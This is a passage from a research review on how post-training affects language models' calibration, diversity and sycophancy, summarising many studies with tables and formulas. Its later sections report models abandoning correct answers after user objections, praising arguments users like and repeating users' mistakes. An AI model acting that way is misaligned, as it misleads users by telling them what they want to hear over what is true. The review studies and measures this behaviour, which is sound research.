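When the answer is a single letter, temperature per token and temperature per response are the same, so the idea should work best for multiple-choice calibration. Early evidence was encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an RLHF model at Anthropic was very poorly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They also cite earlier work from Anthropic in which RLHF models had about the same gender-bias score as an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. They called their calibration test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

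Choosing a temperature in this way is called temperature scaling. Researchers usually pick the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy on questions with known answers. Temperature scaling changes the model's confidence but not its top answer, so accuracy stays the same.

Adjusting a tuned model's temperature can repair its calibration without restoring the base model's behavior. Calibration only requires average confidence to match accuracy, and a model can meet that requirement while giving quite different answers from its base. If tuning had only changed the temperature, the base and tuned models would always choose the same option. Luo and colleagues found that they often don't. The median disagreement rate across their pairs was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. Some of these disagreements are probably near-ties that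 a small change could flip, but rates this high are hard to explain by a change in temperature alone.

Luo and colleagues removed most of the tuned model's calibration error with a single temperature. They fitted it without using the correct answers, by bringing the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. Questions on which the two models disagree can push the fitted temperature too high, so they gave those questions less weight. On MedMCQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 23.1 to 2.8 percentage points for the tuned Llama 3 8B and from 50.4 to 2.9 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B. The average ECE over 12 tuned models after scaling was 5.1 percentage points.

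They also worked out when the fit breaks down. The condition compares two averages of the tuned model's logits over each question's options, one with equal weights and one weighted by the base model's probabilities. Both are then averaged over all the questions, using the question weights. If the second average is not higher than the first, the best temperature is infinite, and the tuned model gives every option the same probability. A temperature can therefore bring the two models together only if the tuned model retains some of the base model's preferences.

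In Luo and colleagues' test, the temperature came from the same dataset as the test questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, checked what happens when it doesn't. They tested four tuned models on multiple-choice questions, with the temperature fitted either to similar questions or to Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses:

| ECE (percentage points) | No scaling | Fitted to Alpaca | Fitted to similar questions |
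|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

Temperature scaling worked on all four models with similar questions, but with Alpaca it made two of them worse. Moving from open-ended instructions to lettered options is a harsh shift, and Jin and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Even so, their result contrasts sharply with that of Kadavath and colleagues, who used a single temperature for three evaluations. The older result may have depended on how similar those evaluations were.

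Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token, and reported calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods. Temperature has little effect on how confident a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models preferred confident phrases to hedged ones even at the maximum temperature.

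A finding that tuning worsened calibration at temperature 1 accurately describes the model at that setting. But fitting a single temperature may remove the effect, so the finding doesn't show that the model has lost the information needed for good confidence estimates. To support that stronger claim, a study also has to report the calibration error after temperature scaling, preferably with the temperature fitted on one task and tested on another.

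### Diversity: raising the temperature helps less

The most direct test of diversity is in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024), though its models are now old. Wu and colleagues had Llama 2 13B and two models tuned from it, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, write ten reviews for each of 742 books, then scored how positive each review was. Vicuna was tuned with SFT (although Jin and colleagues list a smaller version as an RLHF model) and Llama 2 Chat with RLHF. The share of books with an average score above 0.95 was 2.8% for human reviewers, 5.9% for the base model, 44.7% for Vicuna and 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat.

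Wu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p from 0.90 to 1. Higher settings narrowed the gap between the chat model and the human reviewers, but it remained large. The figure of 82.1% already comes from a temperature of 1.2. Asking the model to write as a particular person had a larger effect, lowering that figure to 58.1%. Starting at a temperature of 10 and reducing it over the first 50 tokens didn't help.

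The derivation would predict this if raters had rewarded positive reviews. Such a reward changes which reviews are most likely, and a higher temperature can only weaken that change. It can't weaken it very far before the text becomes incoherent. With no top-p cutoff, 99.8% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews passed a coherence check at temperature 1, but only 51.2% did at 1.5.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why. They separate precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of all plausible text that the model covers. At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable. They estimated that 90% of the probability falls on less than 0.1% of the vocabulary in programming problems and on about 4% in stories. A higher temperature makes good but neglected tokens more likely, but it does the same for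 many thousands of wrong ones. Over a long text, the errors add up. If the chance of a bad token rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance of writing 300 tokens without one falls from 74% to 5%.

In their experiments, recall on a toy arithmetic task rose with temperature at first, then fell to zero. On stories and programming problems, it improved little or not at all before falling. Changing the training loss worked better. For a small Olmo model trained on stories, one of their losses raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 while precision stayed at about 81. They did not compare base models with tuned ones, so their results don't show how much diversity tuning removes, but they do suggest that if training has reduced a model's diversity, raising the temperature is a poor way to restore it.

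A newer study of short stories agrees. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for varied genre, tone, style and names. They compared it with Meta's Instruct version on 100 story prompts, with ten stories for each, using the average distance in meaning between the stories:

| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
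|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| Trained for diversity | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.236 |

Even at its highest temperature, Instruct is far less varied than the other model at its lowest. Human-written stories for the same prompts scored 0.297. These distances are half as large as under the usual definition, so they aren't comparable with those of Karouzos and colleagues. The sweep stops at 1.2, so it shows only that a modest change of temperature can't make up for a difference in training. Both models are tuned, so the base model might have scored anywhere on this scale.

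Other decoding rules don't seem to avoid the trade-off. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) plotted accuracy against diversity for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems as the temperature rose. They repeated this with top-p, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens) and min-p (which drops tokens far less likely than the top one), among others. The curves mostly overlapped. They counted diversity only among correct answers, so incoherent text could not inflate it. For this model, the choice among these rules matters less than where on the curve a study samples. The chat template matters too, since Yun and colleagues found that it weakens the effect of raising the temperature.

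### Three ways to set the temperatures

Researchers who compare the diversity of two models' outputs must choose a temperature for each model. They can use the same temperature for both, use the settings that developers recommend for each, or adjust the temperatures until the outputs are equally good.

The earlier example with three answers shows how much this can matter. Tuning turned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. As a measure of diversity, take the chance that two samples differ:

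| Policy | Base temperature | Tuned temperature | Base diversity | Tuned diversity | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal temperature, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Equal temperature, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Recommended settings | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Equal quality | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100% |

Every row compares the same two models, but the share of diversity that tuning seems to remove ranges from none to four fifths. The recommended settings are those for Olmo 3. In the last row the two distributions are identical, so they score the same on any measure of quality.

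Using the same temperature for both models is the usual policy and the easiest to describe. The table shows that the result still depends on which temperature the study holds fixed, even though such comparisons are often called controlled. The best argument for the policy comes from *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024), which varied the temperature for six model families on a story task. The models' diversity rankings mostly stayed the same, so the study used 0.6 for everything else.

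But their sweep ranked instruction-tuned models against one another, and those models may all be about equally sharp, unlike a base model and its tuned version. Their diversity measurements also used one story from each of many prompts, so differences between prompts probably account for much of the variety. That may be why they saw no consistent effect of temperature on diversity of meaning. The stability of their rankings therefore only weakly supports comparing a base model with its tuned version at a single temperature.

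Recommended settings are suitable for describing how two models differ in use, but not for a claim about training, because part of the difference then comes from the settings the developer recommends. In the table, using those settings is enough to lower the share of diversity kept from 50% to 19%.

Equal quality has a precedent from before today's chatbots. From about 2017, many researchers trained text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes and another tries to tell its output from real text. They reported better samples than those of language models trained in the ordinary way. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, objected that the models might have different implicit temperatures. On a synthetic task, where a known model generates the data and can score any sample exactly, the results were as follows (lower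 is better):

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1, the ordinary language model came last in quality, but at 0.4 it beat every GAN. Its score was even better at 0.001, where a model writes practically the same sentence every time, so quality alone is a bad basis for a ranking. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary language models had better curves than the GANs everywhere, which makes them the better choice whatever balance of quality and diversity a user wants. If the curves had crossed, the choice would have depended on that balance.

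The same procedure would suit the claim that tuning reduces diversity, which often means that tuning reduces diversity by more than the gain in quality justifies. However, the curves depend on how quality and diversity are measured. In a follow-up, *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found its new GAN slightly ahead of an ordinary model on one combined measure of quality and diversity, but on another pair of measures, the ordinary model's samples appeared more diverse.

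With base and tuned models, the curves may also not overlap. A base model that continues a question with more questions won't become a good assistant at any temperature. A tuned model at a high temperature gets worse in a different way, by becoming incoherent, as half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews did. Equal quality scores therefore wouldn't mean that the two models' outputs were comparable. Matching works better on tasks where both models can succeed and a program can check the result. Even then, comparing at equal quality answers a narrower question than comparing at equal temperature. If tuning improves answers partly by removing the unusual ones, the equal-quality comparison excludes the diversity lost that way, while the equal-temperature comparison includes it.

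## Training runs in which one ingredient is varied

To find out which part of post-training causes a difference, researchers have to train the models themselves. They start every run from the same checkpoint and change one ingredient, such as the dataset, the loss or the number of passes through the data. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the ingredient caused the difference, at least for that model and recipe. Such runs are expensive, so most of the experiments below use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

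### Calibration: instruction data and length of training

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples, starting from 175 human-written tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's. The researchers cut both datasets to the same size and tested the model after each of three epochs, or passes through the data.

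They also compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 17 million numbers, while their version of LoRA learns about 66,000.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm, and it made the model better calibrated than the base model on MMLU after one epoch, though calibration then quickly got worse. LoRA training on Alpaca also improved MMLU calibration in the first epoch. With LoRA, further epochs often changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 0.001. SFT could therefore appear to improve calibration after one epoch but harm it after three.

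This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that SFT should preserve calibration because it uses the same loss as pretraining. But that argument works best when the model keeps training on new text. A model that trains on the same few thousand responses three times can lower its loss by memorizing them and giving every token a probability near 1, and this high confidence may carry over to exam questions.

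Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAssistant did less harm because its responses are more varied. They say this is mostly intuition, though a plot of the responses' embeddings supports it. The two datasets also differ in tone and in who wrote them, so swapping one for the other changes several things at once. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also varies the learning rate, which was 0.0003 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

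The paper attributes the early improvement on MMLU to the model getting better at following instructions. Every test prompt opened with an instruction or a short description of the task, and the paper tried no other kind of prompt, so the base model's score may partly reflect an unsuitable prompt.

RLHF did no further harm to calibration, but the experiment's setup weakens this evidence. Training started from the Alpaca model after its third epoch, which SFT had already made overconfident, and used LoRA, which had limited the damage in the SFT runs. The preferences were also ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people.

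### Calibration: a change to the loss

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, kept the SFT data fixed and changed the target. In ordinary SFT, the correct next token has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0. The model can always lower its loss by raising the correct token's logit further. Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the target to all *K* tokens in the vocabulary equally:

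$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k=\text{correct}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.9. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this means the correct token's logit exceeds the others by about 14, and a larger gap raises the loss.

Huang and colleagues trained three base models on three datasets, with and without smoothing. They put five solved examples before each test question. The table gives the ECE on MMLU:

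| Without → with smoothing | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the error in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. It also lowered the error on two other benchmarks. This is good evidence that a detail of the loss can determine how much miscalibration SFT causes. The data also matter, since Llama 3 trained on OpenHermes without smoothing was better calibrated than Llama 3 trained on Alpaca with it.

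The paper's explanation for the harm done by ordinary SFT is less secure. It relies on a theorem that puts an upper limit on calibration error for data unlike the training data. The limit is higher when a model's internal features are more redundant, and earlier work had found that fine-tuning makes features more redundant. But a higher limit only allows for a larger error and doesn't show that the error increased.

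The explanation for smoothing is also incomplete. If a test computes confidence from the four answer letters alone, a model that matched the smoothed target exactly would still show almost 100% confidence in one letter, because the other three would each get a probability of less than one in a million. Smoothing presumably helps because it penalizes large gaps between logits throughout training.

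Huang and colleagues also found that smoothing helped Llama 3 much less at 3 and 1 billion parameters. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't make its predictions very concentrated, so it has little overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this argument, because it has the largest vocabulary of the three models in the table but also by far the largest error. They attribute the large error to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits, but by their theory a cap should make overconfidence harder to reach.

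### Diversity within one prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and compared three versions. The first had only SFT, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. The second was the SFT model trained further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The third, best-of-16, sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without further training.

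They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and measured diversity in two ways. With *D* as any diversity score and *y*ᵢⱼ as the *j*th summary of post *i*,

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(y_{i1},\dots,y_{iK}) \qquad\qquad \text{across-input} = D(y_{11}, y_{21},\dots,y_{N1})$$

A model that writes a different summary for each post, but repeats that summary on every run, has high across-input diversity and no per-input diversity. A model with low across-input diversity writes similar summaries for different posts.

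RLHF greatly reduced diversity among summaries of the same post (per-input diversity), in both wording and meaning. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less diverse than the SFT model's. The models did not differ meaningfully in either case on a third score, which counts contradictions between summaries.

Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF, but its outputs were about as diverse across inputs as those of SFT, or more so. The reward model therefore can't fully explain the small drop in across-input diversity under RLHF, and the way RLHF optimizes against it must contribute. The 16 candidates were sampled at temperature 0.7, which would normally reduce diversity, so the comparison probably understates the difference between best-of-16 and RLHF.

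Kirk and colleagues also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and per-input diversity fell. In the ideal solution, a stronger penalty should restore diversity, so training evidently didn't reach that solution. This weakens the Conjecture researchers' suggestion that the penalty limits how far RLHF can narrow a model's output.

Kirk and colleagues report in their abstract that RLHF significantly reduces diversity compared to SFT, but in early tests on instruction following they found no meaningful difference. They suspect that their diversity scores suit only short texts and that the RLHF model's longer answers distorted the scores. That is plausible, but they still showed the effect only on summarization.

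### Diversity: the objective or the data?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, who had helped measure diversity in Olmo 3, used the same sampling procedure to compare more training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They started from base models and tested how well training on Reddit summaries carried over to news articles. They varied the objective (the loss or reward that training optimizes) and the adaptation strategy (how the training data prepared the model for news).

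In the most effective strategy, pseudo-labeling, a larger model summarized each news article. Its summary became the preferred response, and the dataset's original summary the rejected one. A judge model compared the trained models' news summaries with human ones. When trained only on Reddit data, Llama 3.1 8B won 35.3% to 58.1% of comparisons across SFT, DPO and two other methods that learn from a fixed dataset. With pseudo-labels, it won 78.5% to 83.4% across the same four methods. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the training objective.

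That conclusion concerns quality. For diversity of meaning, which they measured only for Llama's summaries, both choices had large effects:

| Training data and method | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, SFT | 0.46 |
| Reddit and news summaries, SFT | 0.31 |
| Reddit preferences, ORPO | 0.32 |
| Reddit preferences, DPO | 0.24 |
| Pseudo-labels, preference methods using a fixed dataset | 0.07–0.08 |
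| Pseudo-labels, PPO | 0.22 |
| Pseudo-labels, GRPO | 0.25 |

ORPO is a direct preference method that adds a preference term to the SFT loss. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, in which the model trains on its own responses. PPO and GRPO kept about three times as much diversity as the methods that learn from fixed responses when all were trained on the same pseudo-labels. Adding news summaries to the SFT data, with nothing else changed, reduced diversity about as much as switching from SFT to ORPO. Anyone claiming that "preference optimization reduces diversity" therefore needs to specify the data as well as the objective.

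The teacher's style seems to account for much of the collapse under pseudo-labeling. A stock sequence of phrases, opening with "The article discusses", appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 10% of the students', but in only about 0.2% of summaries by humans and by models trained on Reddit data. The judge didn't penalize the stock phrasing, since each summary was fluent by itself.

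Pseudo-labeling also changes both who writes the preferred summaries and what they are about. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two changes by having the same teacher summarize Reddit posts. SFT on those summaries raised the win rate on news from 36.1% to 44.2%, while SFT on the teacher's news summaries raised it to 83.4%, so most of the gain came from the subject. This check measured quality but not diversity.

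### Sycophancy during reinforcement learning

Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants also measured three forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 over the course of its reinforcement learning. Feedback sycophancy is giving more positive comments on an argument when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to match a belief that the user has weakly expressed. Mimicry is repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

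Feedback sycophancy, answer sycophancy and mimicry were all present at the start of the training, so earlier training must have contributed to them. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose as the training went on. In repeat measurements on a 52-billion-parameter model trained with a different preference model (reward model), feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

The 52-billion-parameter model came from the earlier study by Perez and colleagues, who had found that RLHF hardly changed how often their models agreed with a user's opinions. So whether RLHF made this model more sycophantic seems to depend on which kind of sycophancy a study measures.

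The optimization method also mattered. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell when Anthropic used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an older Claude model, but mimicry rose when the same preference model guided Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two tests also started from different models, so the method may not fully explain the difference.

A cleaner comparison changed only the preference model's input, by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. The model then chose consistently less sycophantic responses than it did without the request. So the ordinary preference model favored sycophancy more than necessary, even where optimizing for its scores reduced sycophancy overall.

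### Sycophancy from neutral data

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. They measured how often models gave up correct answers to MMLU questions after an objection. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models had answered correctly, which avoids scoring each model on different questions but limits the test to easy ones. Their main score averages over eleven objections, from "Are you sure?" to the claim that a textbook contradicts the answer.

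Olmo 3 7B abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. In about half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. When Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on such pairs alone, the rate rose to 38.1%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. But the swapped model scored 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.7% for the unswapped one, partly because a fifth of its responses contained no readable answer.

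The chosen teacher, Qwen3-32B, gave up only 13.6% of its own correct answers, so the student became far more sycophantic than the model it was learning from. The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If model *C* writes all the chosen responses and model *R* all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(*p_C*/*p_R*). In the ideal solution from the section on temperature, this gives

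$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student learns from the ratio between the teachers. The larger Qwen model gave up its correct answers about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which gave up 0.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 44.9% and Llama 3.2 1B gave up 24.2%, a ratio of less than 2. A student trained on this Llama pair reached only 22.2%, as the formula would suggest.

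Over 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In most pairs the larger model was also the more sycophantic, so the students might have been learning to resemble larger models. The OLMo 2 models help separate the two explanations because the 7B version is more sycophantic than the 32B one. The student's rate was 17.9% when the 7B model's responses were the chosen ones and 11.9% when the labels were reversed. The difference is modest, but its direction fits the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size.

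The formula strictly applies only to prompts like those in training, and almost none of these contained an objection. Only 4% of the examples in Olmo 3's DPO data were conversations of several turns, and just 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, none of which showed sycophantic agreement. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples barely reduced sycophancy. It seems to come from many examples that each look harmless, but how it carries over to objections remains unexplained.

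Training on both chosen and rejected responses raised the rate more than training on the chosen ones alone. SFT on the chosen responses brought it to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, although SFT used a higher learning rate. Six other preference methods produced rates of 32.4% to 44.5%. The highest rate is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second answers were unreadable.

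Whether DPO raises or lowers sycophancy can depend on which model wrote the responses it trains on. In the official Tülu 3 8B, the sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Blank and colleagues then repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, changing only the responses, which came from the two Qwen models. The rate rose to 27.0%.

The result also depends on the objection. Blank and colleagues tried six more that named a specific wrong answer:

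| Correct answers given up (%) | Objection names no answer | Objection names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Olmo 3, official DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Olmo 3, DPO on Qwen pairs | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| Olmo 3, DPO on swapped Qwen pairs | 0.6 | 81.7 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3, official DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3, DPO on Qwen pairs | 27.0 | 59.7 |

When the user's objection suggests an answer, Olmo 3 gives in almost every time even before DPO, so DPO can hardly raise the rate. For Tülu 3 the effect reverses, and the retrained model gives in less often than its SFT checkpoint. Blank and colleagues say the choice of objection doesn't affect their findings because it mostly preserves the models' order. But that order isn't preserved in these before-and-after comparisons, so the finding should be limited to objections that don't suggest an answer.

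### What the experiments held fixed

Careful control of the training doesn't make a result robust to the choices made in testing. Most of these studies used one prompt format and one decoding setting for each measure:

| Study | Model before the change | Prompt | Decoding | Varied in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Base model | One introduction per task, five examples for MMLU | Next-token probabilities | Neither |
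| Huang and colleagues | Same SFT without smoothing | Five examples | Answer probabilities | Neither |
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT model | A post to summarize | Temperature 1 | Neither |
| Karouzos and colleagues | SFT model | A text to summarize | Temperature 1 | Neither |
| Anthropic | Start of reinforcement learning | One test for each form of sycophancy | Temperature 1 for free text | Neither |
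| Blank and colleagues | SFT model | 17 objections | Greedy | Prompt |

Both diversity studies compare preference training with SFT, so they don't show how far tuned models differ from base models. They also sampled at only one temperature, so they can't show how much of the lost diversity a higher temperature would restore.

The recipes are also unlike those of deployed assistants. Zhu and colleagues used at most 11,000 OpenAssistant examples, about a hundredth of the number in Tülu 3's SFT. Kirk and colleagues' summarization models learned a single task. Developers of commercial systems combine many datasets and stages, and an ingredient may act differently when combined with others, as DPO did in Tülu 3 when the responses changed. Anthropic's measurements come from a deployed system, but the company didn't train a second Claude 2 with one ingredient changed. Released lineages such as Olmo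 3 have realistic recipes that outsiders can inspect, although their successive checkpoints usually differ in both method and data.

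## Sycophancy measured at every training stage

A comparison of a base model with its released version gives one number for everything that happened in between. When developers also publish the checkpoints from intermediate stages, researchers can split that number into steps:

$$m(\text{final}) - m(\text{base}) = [m(\text{SFT}) - m(\text{base})] + [m(\text{DPO}) - m(\text{SFT})] + [m(\text{final}) - m(\text{DPO})]$$

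Different training stages can change sycophancy in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues measured how often SmolLM3 gave up a correct answer after a rebuttal. The rate fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after midtraining, rose to 53.4% after SFT, and then fell to 42.6% in the final model. Comparing only the base and final models would show a decrease but miss that SFT more than doubled the rate.

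Comparing consecutive stages is still not a controlled experiment. The step from base to SFT often changes the prompt format as well as the training. SmolLM3's last step involves no training, because its developers made the final model by merging the preference-tuned checkpoint with a long-context version.

Several groups published stage-by-stage or paired measurements of sycophancy in 2026. The groups disagree about whether sycophancy comes from pretraining, SFT or preference optimization, partly because they measured different things.

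### Gap, push and flip

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 8B (which starts from the Llama base), Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added first line such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers measured the probability of each option letter immediately after "Answer:", so no judge had to interpret the responses.

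They work with three quantities. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer *a* over the suggested option *x*, in log-probability. The push is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes. A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap:

$$\text{gap} = \ln p(a) - \ln p(x) \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}} \qquad \text{flip} \Rightarrow \text{push} \ge \text{gap}_{\text{before}}$$

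Suppose a base model initially gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer 0.20, a log-probability gap of 1.10. Its tuned version gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a gap of 4.55. The suggestion reduces the gap by 2 in both models, which divides the odds favoring the original answer by 7.4. The base model's odds fall from 3 to 0.41, so it switches to the suggested answer. The tuned model's odds fall from 95 to 12.9, so it keeps its original answer. The tuned model is therefore less sycophantic by flip rate, although the suggestion moved both models equally. If the tuned model's original answer had been wrong, the same large gap would have kept it from switching to a correct suggestion.

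The real models behaved similarly. Tuning increased the top answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, while MMLU accuracy changed by at most 3 points. The firmer tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models after "I think the answer is X", even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

### Claims in the prompt

Every base model shifted toward the option named in the added line, and the size of the shift depended on the speaker. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor has more influence than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The direction was the same for the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases (ten comparisons in five lineages on four datasets). Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

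Part of this deference is priming. The line "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added about one logit beyond the effect of that neutral line. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models it added two to four, while the Llama and Tülu models stayed near their base. The order of the sources is therefore largely inherited from the base models, but in three of the five lineages tuning added at least half of the extra weight given to a named source.

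The result doesn't depend much on the chat template. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without one, and in the base models the template changed each suggestion's push by at most 1.3 logits. It noticeably changed the order of the suggestions only in Qwen2.5. The tuned Llama, Tülu and OLMo 2 models were about as firm without the template, so their firmness comes from the weights. Mistral Instruct, however, had a typical lead of 5 to 8 logits without the template and 14 to 16 with it.

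Size made little difference either. In Llama models up to 70B parameters and Qwen2.5 models up to 72B, the base models' lead stayed between 2 and 5 logits, and the push didn't shrink. The 70B Llama base model was less firm than the 8B tuned model.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 23 pairs of base and tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. The paper used questions with one right and one wrong option, and added lines in which a user, an authority or someone offering a bribe endorsed the wrong one. On identical items, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, and the median gap rose by 10.75 logits.

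Whether tuning also made the models easier to sway depends on the unit of measurement. In logits, the endorsements moved the tuned models further than the base models, by a median of 2.67. But the tuned models' gaps are also spread about four times as widely, and relative to that spread there was no detectable difference. Raw logits determine whether an answer flips, so they are the right unit for predicting behavior. The relative figure is better for judging whether tuning changed how much a claim counts compared with everything else in the prompt.

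The average also hides a reversal in some models, most of them small. Tuning made the model more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs and less robust in six, measured by the endorsement that harmed each model most. Five of those six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. The effect also depended on the kind of endorsement. Tuning lowered the flip rate by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief but by only 0.7 when someone offered a bribe, so a study that used only bribes would have found almost no effect. All of these results are based on 87 distinct questions.

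De Marez and colleagues point out a possible conflict with work on calibration. If a large gap is partly overconfidence, training that removes the overconfidence could make a model flip more often. Temperature scaling wouldn't have this effect, because it divides the gap and the push by the same number.

### A study in which base models almost never flip

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found almost the opposite. They gave five pairs of models seven kinds of misleading cue and counted how often a correct answer changed to the one the cue pointed to:

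| Flipped answers | Base | Tuned (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

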